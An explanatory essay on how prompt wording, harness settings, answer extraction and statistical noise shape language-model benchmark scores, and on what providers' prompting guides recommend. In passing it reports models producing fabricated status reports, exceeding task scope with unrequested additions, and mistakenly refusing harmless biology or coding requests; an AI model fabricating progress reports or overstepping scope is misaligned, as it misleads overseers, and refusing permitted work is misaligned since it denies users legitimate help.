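# Providers' prompting guides and the measurement of model capability

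## How a prompt becomes part of a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a language model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Companies that develop models (providers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish benchmark scores when they release a model. They also publish prompting guides, which advise customers on how to word requests and which settings to choose. A prompt is the whole text that a model receives before it answers. Every benchmark question reaches the model inside a prompt, so whoever runs the benchmark has to make the same kinds of choices that the guides address, and the score depends to some degree on those choices.

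GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) cites scores of 65% for people with a PhD in the right field and 34% for skilled outsiders with web access. In one question that the report prints, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to choose the energy difference that would let a physicist tell the two levels clearly apart: (A) 10⁻⁹ eV, (B) 10⁻¹¹ eV, (C) 10⁻⁸ eV or (D) 10⁻⁴ eV. A short-lived state's energy is blurred by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state the blur is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV, so the answer is D, the only option larger than that.

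### From the question to a percentage

A harness is the software that sends this question to a model and scores the reply. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes the parts of a popular one, the LM Evaluation Harness: a source of questions, instructions for building a prompt from each question, a type of request to send to the model, and rules for processing the reply. Almost every stage can cause the harness to miss a correct answer.

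The prompt template is the fixed text around each question. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares the templates for GPQA Diamond in four public code libraries and finds that all four differ. One ends by prompting the model to think step by step. Two require the last line of the reply to consist of "Answer:" and a letter, and the fourth asks for the final answer as one of the option letters. A model that solves a physics problem but ends its reply with "so the gap must be 10⁻⁴ eV" instead of an option letter gets no credit under a strict reading of the last three templates.

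Many harnesses also send a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. OpenAI's simple-evals library sends the company's older models the line "You are a helpful assistant", two Claude models a long text, and reasoning models no system prompt. So models tested with the same harness do not always receive the same prompt. A system prompt that asks for short, chatty replies could make the model leave out the line that the scorer needs.

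Some evaluators add few-shot examples, which are worked questions with their answers, before the real question. The harness in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) draws them with a fixed random seed so every model gets the same ones. Models tend to copy the format of these examples. If the examples end in a bare letter but the scorer requires "Answer: D", a model that copies them will be marked wrong.

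The score also depends on the model's settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at one step. The four libraries have defaults of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and above zero a model can pick D on one run and C on the next. Reasoning effort, a setting in the programming interface (API) through which software reaches a model, controls how much the model thinks before and while it answers. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through outside hosting companies, one host never received the right effort value, and the model performed the same at all three levels. The model also needed more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, but several hosts allowed fewer. A reply cut off during reasoning may contain no answer to mark.

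Once the model has replied, the harness has to find the answer in the text, usually with a pattern-matching rule. Most models now make this easy. *ABCD* (2026) found that about 98% of outputs from most of the models it tested followed the format that the prompt requested. Older models followed it less reliably. On Epoch AI's strict scoring, which gives no points unless the reply contains "Answer:" and a letter, open-mistral-7b got 13% on GPQA Diamond, about half of what blind guessing would score. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction methods to open reasoning models. In one reply the model had put the text of its chosen option, without the letter, inside a mathematical box, and the strict rule found nothing. Looser rules also make errors. A rule that takes the last lone capital letter would wrongly return A from "D. A gap of this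 size is easy to resolve".

All of this belongs to generation scoring, in which the model writes an answer and the harness extracts and checks it. Likelihood scoring does without the writing. The harness attaches each option to the prompt in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

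The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. This method needs no rule for extracting an answer, but every token adds a negative number to the total, so long options start at a disadvantage. Harnesses offer corrections, such as dividing the total by the option's length in tokens or bytes, and different corrections can select different answers. The model also can't reason before answering, because the harness scores each option directly after the question. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses likelihood scoring for base models, which have only learned to continue text, and generation scoring for models that can follow instructions. Biderman and colleagues point out that many APIs do not reveal the probabilities, so evaluators of commercial models often have to use generation scoring.

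Finally, evaluators decide how to turn marks into a percentage. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, every GPQA Diamond question 100 times. The model beat random guessing by 5 percentage points when a question counted as passed only if all 100 answers were right, and by 22 when 51 right answers were enough.

### One question in three forms

An evaluator could justify asking a model the question about the two quantum states in any of the following ways.

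| Form | What follows the two lifetimes | What earns the mark | A correct reply that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Options (A) to (D), and a request to end with "Answer:" and a letter | "Answer: D" | "The difference must be 10⁻⁴ eV" |
| Digits | The same options as 1 to 4, and a request to end with the option's number | 4 | "Option 4, since the blur is only 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV", if the rule takes the last digit |
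| No options | "Roughly how far apart must the energies be for the levels to be distinguishable?" | Any reply that a second model judges equivalent to "about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV" | "About 3 × 10⁻⁷ eV", which follows from a common version of the formula with an extra factor of two |

A prompt can ask for the same answer as a letter or a digit, and a careful extraction rule would treat the two alike. A careless rule can even err in the model's favour. For example, a rule that reads only the last digit would credit the bare value 10⁻⁴ eV, because the exponent happens to match the option's number.

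Removing the options from a multiple-choice question changes what it tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that multiple choice measures whether a model can separate a right answer from wrong ones, while most uses require it to produce one. To show how far separation alone can go, they trained a small model to pick the answer from the options without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with ten options per question, where chance gives 10%. They propose showing the model only the question and having an LLM judge, a second language model, check the reply against a reference answer. This needs questions that point to a single answer. The original GPQA question doesn't do so without its options, since any energy difference well above 10⁻⁶ eV would be right, so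 the table has to reword the question and change the reference answer. Some of the gap between scores on the two versions would then come from the rewording.

### What a score can mean

Suppose the evaluator chooses the letters and publishes 85%. Strictly, that number measures the model's performance with one prompt. Readers commonly take it to mean either how well the model does with the prompts people typically write or how well it can do at best.

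In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) turned these readings into separate measures. They tested a model on many paraphrases of each task's instruction, then took the mean accuracy as average performance and the highest as maximum performance. The two can differ widely. On a rhyming task, one small model from 2023 had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. Both measures depend on which paraphrases are tested. An average over machine-made paraphrases represents ordinary use only if people write similar prompts, and a maximum over 200 paraphrases may miss a better prompt that nobody tried. The maximum also slightly overstates the model's performance, because the best prompt's score is partly luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming it on new questions.

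The right measure for a buyer depends on how it will use the model. A company that will run the model behind one fixed instruction, and has the resources to tune that instruction, should look at the model's maximum score across prompts. A company that buys chat subscriptions for its staff will get results that depend on how they write their prompts and on the chat product itself. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat product in spring 2026. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API, and adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts did not reliably close the gap.

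Researchers mostly want to know which of several models is better, so they can accept a score that is too low if it is equally too low for every model. But a prompt that suits one model and hampers another can change their ranking. Researchers check for this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order, near 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

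Relying on a single prompt is especially risky when a safety evaluator is testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A low score may reflect a clumsy prompt, and an attacker could try others. The evaluator therefore needs elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists the quality of the prompting strategy among the factors that can leave a measured result below what a model can do. Typical performance still matters for other safety questions, such as how often ordinary users receive harmful advice.

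### How much of a difference is chance

Whichever meaning an evaluator has in mind, 198 questions give a blurred view of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. The score then has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured percentage and the one that the whole pool would give. For a model that gets 85% on GPQA Diamond it is

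√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. If an evaluator compares two prompts as though each had faced a separate exam, the two errors combine to 3.6 points, and the scores must differ by about 7 points to pass the customary test of significance. A prompt effect of 2 points amounts to four questions. On one run, nobody can tell it from chance. Epoch AI met this problem when it varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

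Comparing the prompts question by question is more precise. Both prompts are tested on the same questions, so much of the variation due to which questions were sampled cancels out. Miller gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If the question scores under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.6 points to 2.5, and a gap of 5 points is enough to distinguish the prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a reduction of about this size was typical when comparing pairs of models on many benchmarks. He expects a larger reduction when the two things compared are very similar, as two prompts for one model often are.

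Much of the remaining noise arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs, and averaging repeated answers reduces this noise. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference between two typical models at 11 points for separate exams, 8 for a paired comparison, and 2 to 4 for a paired comparison with averaging. An evaluator who runs the model enough times can therefore detect a 2-point prompt effect. Lowering the temperature is no substitute for averaging, and Miller works through a case in which it triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove.

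Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that rerunning one template tests only whether the computation repeats, and that testing the robustness of the measurement requires changing the wording, the order of the options or the examples. Sixteen runs under one prompt can give a very precise score for that prompt without showing how the model would score under another.

### Who chooses

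Readers often cannot tell which prompt produced a score. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. More recently, however, it has found that providers' scores on this benchmark match independent ones.

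The maintainers of the LM Evaluation Harness set their defaults by a written order of preference: first any procedure that model developers agree on, then the benchmark's official code, then evaluators' common practice, and finally their own judgement. One reason Biderman and colleagues give for putting developers first is that developers have the earliest access to new models and tend to know the most productive ways to test them. The same paper warns that developers are under pressure to choose flattering prompts, and that the field lets them "grade their own homework". Both observations are plausible, but they support different answers to the question of who should choose the prompt and by what rule.

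## What the providers' guides recommend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write their guides mainly for developers who build products on their models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* covers the company's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* applies to all current Claude models, up to Claude Fable 5.2, and links to separate pages on individual models. Google's *Prompt design strategies* is a general guide to its Gemini models. Google also has a shorter guide to Gemini 3, which is no longer its newest model.

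### Current advice by topic

All three companies ask for clear and specific instructions. Anthropic compares Claude to "a brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know how the firm works. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague with little background, because wording that would confuse the colleague will confuse Claude too. It also recommends giving reasons. For example, a ban on ellipses works better if the prompt explains that a speech engine will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. Google warns that a clear instruction can be too broad. If a user asks for a company's profit and adds "Do not infer", Gemini 3 may fail to do basic arithmetic with the figures it was given. Google suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text and to use no outside information.

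The companies differ more on few-shot examples. Google recommends that developers "always include few-shot examples", and adds that clear enough examples can replace the instructions. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and expects a few good ones to improve accuracy as well. OpenAI has become more sparing with examples. Its *Using GPT-5.6*, which covers an earlier 2026 model, advises keeping them when they express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness.

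Examples in a prompt matter to an evaluator because they can change which answer a model gives, as well as how it writes the answer. In one of Google's demonstrations, the prompt asks Gemini to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. Without examples, Gemini picks the longer explanation because it has more detail. When Google adds two worked examples in which the shorter explanation wins, Gemini picks the shorter one.

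The guides' advice on roles is more modest than the popular habit of telling a model that it is a world expert. Anthropic recommends setting a role in the system prompt to focus the model's behaviour and tone, and its one-sentence example describes a coding assistant specialising in Python. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* opens with one or two sentences on the model's function and job. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, a news report on that guide, treats this as a comeback for roles, which some practitioners had dismissed as useless or even harmful. The GPT-6.2 guide has no advice on roles. Google warns that Gemini 3 will sometimes ignore other instructions in order to maintain an assigned persona. None of the three providers claims in these passages that giving a model an expert role will make it more capable in that field.

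Long prompts need a way to separate instructions from material. Anthropic favours XML tags, pairs of labels that mark where a piece of text begins and ends. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, suggests Markdown headings for the sections of a prompt and XML tags around documents. Google uses plain prefixes such as "Text:" and "The answer is:", and asks for the same formatting in every example.

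The guides differ on how to order the parts of a prompt. For inputs of more than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic advises placing documents near the top, above the question, the instructions and the examples. It says this improves performance across all models but gives no figure. It also suggests asking Claude to quote the relevant passages before starting the task. Google likewise puts the question after the data, with an opening such as "Based on the entire document above", because Gemini 3 sometimes stops at the first relevant passage. It also advises putting the most important restrictions on the last line, since the model may drop them if they come too early.

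OpenAI recommends nearly the reverse. Its general guide puts the model's identity first in the standing instructions, followed by rules, examples and supporting documents, which usually go near the end. Documents change from request to request, and text that stays the same is cheaper to process if it comes first, because OpenAI can reuse earlier work on it. An OpenAI help page also puts instructions at the beginning. The two approaches are closer than they look, because the user's question in an OpenAI application usually arrives in a later message and so still follows the documents. They differ in whether the rules and examples come before or after the documents.

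"Step-by-step instructions" can mean either chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason before it answers, or a list of steps for the model to carry out. Most current models reason before answering without being told to, and Anthropic now treats chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for when a developer has turned the model's thinking off. Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, but finds that a general prompt such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a handwritten plan. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly advised developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. In its *Thinking prompting guide*, Google suggests trying explicit steps when the first attempt gives disappointing results.

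On length, self-checking and autonomy, the advice depends more on the model than on the company.

| Model | Length | Self-checking | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Concise by default, so review old requests for brevity | Ask it to confirm that it has done everything requested | May stop and wait for approval, so tell it to continue on reasonable assumptions |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Sometimes writes few progress updates, so ask for an opening line and regular updates | Anthropic's general advice applies: ask for a check against stated criteria | Has its own guidance on finishing long tasks, on approvals and on caution that builds up |
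| Claude Fable 5 | Can elaborate too much, but a short request for brevity is enough | On long tasks, order checks at regular intervals | Occasionally does things nobody requested or stops early, so set limits and say when to pause |
| Claude Opus 5 | Writes long replies, and lower effort does not reliably shorten them, so ask for brevity | Remove requests to verify or double-check | Can widen a task, so state its scope |
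| Gemini 3 | Brief by default, so ask for a chattier style if the product needs one | Ask it to confirm that it has the information or tool before it answers | No comparable advice |

Anthropic gives opposite advice on self-checking for two models of the same generation. Its guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete phrases like "double-check your answer", because the model already checks its work and the extra request adds cost without improving the result. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicit checking on long tasks, preferably by subagents, which are further copies of a model that the main model assigns work to. A subagent with a fresh context tends to find more problems than the main model finds by criticising itself.

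Much of this advice corrects the habits of specific models. When a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait, so OpenAI suggests the instruction "persist until you've completed the task the user asked for". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has a longer instruction for the same fault. Anthropic reports that much of its effect comes from the opening, a statement that the user isn't watching. The habit can lower scores on benchmarks of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Usually nobody is there to reply "go ahead", so an agent that pauses for permission may leave the task unfinished and get no credit.

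### Reversals between model generations

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, included explicit planning instructions. In July 2026, the company's general guide still had such an instruction, which begins "You must plan extensively" and also requires extensive reflection on the result of every tool call. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* describes the next model as "prompt-sensitive". According to OpenAI, small changes to a prompt's structure, its limits on length or the reasoning setting often brought large gains in correctness.

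The advice reversed in spring 2026, when OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* opened by advising developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family. It told them to set their old prompts aside and begin with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract" (quoted in Willison, 2026), meaning the shortest prompt with which the product still does what its customers expect. OpenAI explained that earlier models had needed more detailed prompts to stay on track, but that with GPT-5.5 the same detail could add noise, narrow the range of solutions the model considers, or make its answers mechanical.

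The guide discourages a prompt that begins "First inspect A, then inspect B, then compare every field" and continues through every remaining step. It recommends one that tells the model to "Resolve the customer's issue end to end" and lists what must be true when it finishes, for example that it has decided whether the customer is eligible based on the policy and the account data. OpenAI also asked developers to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that later in 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users similar advice.

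The shift was uneven. OpenAI's general guide by then addressed its planning instruction to GPT-5.5, so for a time two official pages gave conflicting advice on that model. Prompts have not kept getting shorter, either. The sample instructions for finishing a task in the GPT-6.2 guide run to several paragraphs, and their call to persist closely resembles the older line "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". Advice on initiative has also moved back and forth. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes instructions for making that model less eager to gather context, whereas the GPT-6.2 guide recommends a bias towards action.

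Anthropic's advice has changed in a similar way. Earlier Claude models sometimes failed to use a tool when they should have, so developers wrote instructions in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, and the same emphasis can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic therefore recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". For Claude Fable 5, it also warns that skills (files of instructions that an agent loads when needed) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower the quality of the output. It suggests removing instructions wherever the model does better without them.

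Anthropic applied this advice to Claude Code, its coding agent. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Staff who read records of real sessions had found contradictory instructions within single requests. For example, one instruction asked the model to leave documentation as appropriate, and another told it not to add comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason through the conflict. Anthropic replaced the old prompt's limit of one short line for comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

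According to the same article, giving examples is one of the practices that Anthropic has reversed. Its first rule for tools was once to show the model how to use them, but it now finds that examples confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. This finding concerns tools, not questions with a fixed answer, and Anthropic's general guide still recommends examples. The suggested remedy for Fable 5.1's tendency to copy sentences from sources without quotation marks is a complete worked example.

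Anthropic says prompts for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes, but the two models differ in some details. Many prompts contain rules against bullet points and bold type because older models overused them. Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, so Anthropic advises deleting those rules or saying when formatting is appropriate. The same effort level also doesn't correspond to the same amount of thinking in the two models, and at medium effort Fable 5.1 roughly matches Fable 5 at a lower cost. An evaluator who sets both models to "high" may therefore not be comparing them at the same amount of thinking.

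These reversals make old benchmark templates suspect. A template from 2024 may contain a stern demand about format or a request to re-check the answer, added to correct a weakness that newer models no longer have. The line may now have no effect, or it may use extra tokens or lower accuracy. The guides give reasons to look for such lines, but not enough evidence to estimate how much any one of them changes a score.

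### What kind of document a guide is

The guides are support material for people building products, and they mostly cover what those people need. The prompting advice for GPT-6.2 covers writing style, task completion, coding style and web page design. Anthropic's general guide includes long blocks of text for applications that handle payments or answer questions about children's medicines. Some advice concerns only the user's experience. OpenAI recommends having GPT-5.5 send a short message before starting a long task, because this makes the product feel faster "without changing the underlying task".

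Less of the guides' advice concerns correctness. Anthropic's page on Fable 5.1 opens with a list of 16 problems that a developer might notice. Two are plainly about wrong or incomplete answers: the model relies on memory at low effort when it should search, and it misses detail in charts. A few others, such as unfinished tasks and mistaken refusals, would lower an agent's score. The rest include dense prose, too few progress updates, slow use of tools and rewriting whole files for small changes. Anthropic says that calling tools one at a time doesn't reduce answer quality.

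Google's general guide contains the example closest to an ordinary benchmark question. The prompt lists four categories, including mythology, and asks Gemini which one *The Odyssey* belongs to. The model answers correctly, but in a full sentence with an explanation. Google then rephrases the request as a multiple-choice problem, which produces a shorter answer. The shorter answer is easier to extract, but the model chose the right category both times.

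When the companies do report tests, they give few details. Anthropic states that an instruction to check each progress claim against a tool result "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" from Fable 5, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It also reports that telling Fable 5.1 not to make unrequested additions reduced them substantially "with no measurable change in task success". Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. OpenAI reports higher scores for coding agents with leaner prompts, but calls the figures directional.

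The pages don't give the number of tasks, a margin of error or the full text of the prompts compared, so a reader can't judge how large an effect the tests could have detected. This matters most for findings of no difference. "No measurable loss" from a shorter system prompt could mean that the two prompts performed almost identically over thousands of tasks, or that the test was too small to reveal a loss of several points. The advice is reasonable for a developer in either case, because the shorter prompt is cheaper and simpler, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the prompt affects the score needs the missing numbers.

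Most of the other recommendations come without any reported test, though the providers may have run some. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI attributes its recommendations to internal testing and customer feedback, and a provider can see how a model fails across far more applications than any outside evaluator can. This experience helps identify what might go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how large an effect will be on a particular benchmark, because customers report the failures they notice and their tasks may be very different from those in the benchmark.

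The companies' own caveats are consistent with this. Anthropic tells readers to treat any technique that names a model "as measured on that model" and to test it before using it on another. OpenAI calls the patterns in its GPT-5.5 guide starting points. In its general guide, OpenAI describes prompting as "a mix of art and science" and warns that even different snapshots, or dated versions, of models in one family may respond differently. It therefore advises developers to fix the version they use and to build tests they can rerun whenever the prompt or the model changes. In the cloud edition of *Prompt design strategies*, Google writes that there is "no right or wrong way to design a prompt" and calls rigorous testing crucial.

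### Following the advice in a benchmark

Suppose an evaluator follows each provider's guide when giving its model the GPQA question about the two quantum states. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the evaluator would write a prompt containing the question, the options and clear instructions for formatting the last line. Reasoning effort would start at medium, OpenAI's suggestion for new applications, and the evaluator would not set a temperature because the model no longer accepts one. For Gemini 3, the evaluator would add a few solved questions, put the format requirement last and leave the temperature at 1.0, because Google warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance on mathematical and reasoning tasks. For Opus 5, the evaluator would separate the question from the options with XML tags, start at high effort and leave out any request to double-check.

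Each of these set-ups is reasonable, and nothing in them concerns physics, but they differ in ways that could affect the score, particularly in the effort setting. Anthropic describes this setting for Fable 5 and 5.1 as the main control for trading intelligence against speed and cost. The recommended starting levels, medium for one model and high for another, don't represent the same amount of thinking. Both are suggestions for customers who also care about cost, so an evaluator who wants a model's best performance would have to try the higher settings too.

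The guides are most useful to an evaluator where they describe an outright failure, such as a model declining to answer. Opus 5 and Fable 5 may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their internal reasoning, and a benchmark template that requires every step of the model's thinking before the final letter comes close to such a request. If the evaluator has set up automatic fallback for Fable 5, the declined question goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the published score combines answers from two models. Without the fallback, the harness receives a refusal and probably marks it wrong. Anthropic recommends asking Opus 5 for a short explanation of the answer instead.

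Safety filters raise a similar problem because they can stop harmless requests. On Fable 5 they cover some biology and life-science content, possibly including some of GPQA's biology questions. Anthropic reports fewer mistaken refusals for Fable 5.1, but still suggests asking whether a program has any bugs instead of whether it compiles without errors, since the second phrasing is more likely to set off the filter. An evaluator who used the second phrasing could record a refusal as a failure of programming skill.

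The caveats also limit what an evaluator can conclude from having followed a guide. If an evaluator compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.6, for example, and gives both a prompt that follows the Opus 5 page, the older model goes without the verification request that Anthropic's general guide recommends for coding and mathematics. If each model gets the prompt that Anthropic recommends for it, the measured improvement combines the change of model with the change of prompt. Neither design is wrong, but the first measures how the models perform under the same instructions, and the second measures how they perform under their provider's current advice.

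The advice to test on one's own tasks is harder for an evaluator to follow than for a developer. A developer can collect typical requests for a product, try several prompts and keep the one that works best. An evaluator's typical task is the benchmark itself, and choosing the prompt that scores highest on its questions would inflate the score and favour whichever model received the most attempts. The evaluator therefore needs a separate set of similar questions for choosing the prompt, and should spend about the same effort on every model. GPQA Diamond is too small to set questions aside without making the final score noticeably less precise.

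"We followed the provider's guide" is also a poor description of a prompt. Two careful evaluators could follow the same company's advice and write different prompts. OpenAI's general guide places examples in the developer message, which holds the application's standing instructions, while OpenAI's *Prompting* places them in user messages. Google's general guide encourages developers to experiment with temperature, but its Gemini 3 guide strongly recommends leaving the setting alone. The more specific page should presumably take precedence, though the companies don't always say so. They also revise their guides as new models come out, so a link in a paper may later lead to different advice. An evaluator who relies on a guide therefore has to publish the exact prompt and settings, and the date on which the guide recommended them.

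## The case for one fixed prompt for every model

An evaluator can avoid interpreting the providers' guides by sending every model the same text with the same settings. If only the model changes between two runs, a difference in score must come from the model or from chance. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) make this argument for HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University. They hold the prompting method constant because they want to measure the language model itself, not a system built around it for one task.

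The rule also stops a provider from choosing a flattering prompt for its own model. Google once compared its Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Gemini scored 90.04% with an elaborate form of chain-of-thought prompting, while GPT-4's score came from an ordinary prompt with five worked examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this comparison as one reason for testing all models themselves.

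Gemini 1.0 Pro's MMLU scores show why evaluators need to share the exact prompt and not just the name of a method. With five examples in the prompt, Google reported 71.8%, outside researchers got 65.2%, and Mai and Liang got 70.0%.

Using a single prompt is also cheap. The first HELM study tested 30 models in 4,939 runs, which took about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in API fees and 19,500 GPU hours. Ten prompts per model would have cost roughly ten times as much, and tuning a prompt for each model would have added staff time. With one prompt, Liang and colleagues could afford to test nearly every model on every task. Before HELM, published results for the average model covered 17.9% of the suite's 16 core tasks, often under different conditions. HELM raised that figure to 96%.

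### HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness

HELM's original prompt for an MMLU anatomy question begins "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." Five solved questions follow, then the new question with options A to D and "Answer:". The harness sets the temperature to 0 and limits the model to one token, which should be the letter of its answer. Every model gets the same five examples for every question. Liang and colleagues ran each test three times with different examples to see how much the selection mattered, and they published all the prompts and replies. They kept the wording plain because they wanted developers to build models that respond to direct language and don't need "model-specific incantations".

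The LM Evaluation Harness, which the non-profit EleutherAI maintains, gives each task a default configuration file that fixes the prompt, the type of request and the scoring. Users can change the prompt by editing one line. Researchers can then describe their whole set-up in a paper by naming the task, any changes and the software version. The harness also reports standard errors automatically and can save every reply for others to inspect.

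Providers still influence its default prompts, however, because the maintainers give first priority to any procedure that model developers agree on. Biderman and colleagues explain that researchers often have little choice, because if a company never releases a model, others can only compare their results with its published score by copying its procedure. A common prompt prevents each company from picking its own, but it may still suit the companies whose procedures became the standard.

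### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested all models the same way using the LM Evaluation Harness. Users noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs: the code from MMLU's creators, HELM and the harness.

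The prompts were almost the same. HELM and the harness both put "Question:" before the question, and the harness also put "Choices:" before the options and left out the opening line about the subject. The programs differed more in how they determined a model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written some other word. HELM gave credit only if the correct letter was the model's most likely next token. The harness scored each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its letter and full text.

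| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B, a model from Abu Dhabi, came first under the harness and third under the other two programs. The harness also narrowed the range of scores. Compared with the other programs, it scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower and GPT-NeoX-20B 7 points higher. The other programs had placed GPT-NeoX-20B close to the 25% expected from guessing. Hugging Face calls the gap for LLaMA-65B a 30% difference, which is correct only as a proportion of the lower score. The company also considered adopting the program with the highest average, which it identified as the original code. By its own figures, HELM is slightly ahead,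 at 42.6% against 42.3% over the eight models.

The harness's maintainers rewrote their MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. A user in the discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* had already reported that a later version of the harness would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average, and blamed a fault in how the older version split text into tokens. A fixed protocol therefore has to specify the software version too. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

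Hugging Face concluded that the field needs open, standardised benchmarks, because an "MMLU score" means little unless everyone uses the same code. This is right for comparisons between papers. But its leaderboard already used the same prompt and scoring for every model when it ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, and two other reasonable standards reversed that order.

### Whether an identical prompt is a fair one

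A fixed prompt preserves the models' ranking only if it lowers all their scores by about the same amount. It may not, because a template can be much closer to one model's training than to another's.

Biderman and colleagues tested this on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the harness compares the probabilities of each answer's text. In the MMLU format, the prompt also lists the options, and the harness compares the probabilities of their letters. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with cloze and 25.9% with the MMLU format, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% and 72.4%. Mistral's lead was therefore 9.9 points with cloze and 46.5 points with the MMLU format.

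On the easier questions from the same source, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze and 26.5% with letters. When Biderman and colleagues read its replies, they found it was failing to follow the letter format. They write that if letters had been the standard format from the start, they could easily have blamed the training data and wasted many hours of staff and computing time.

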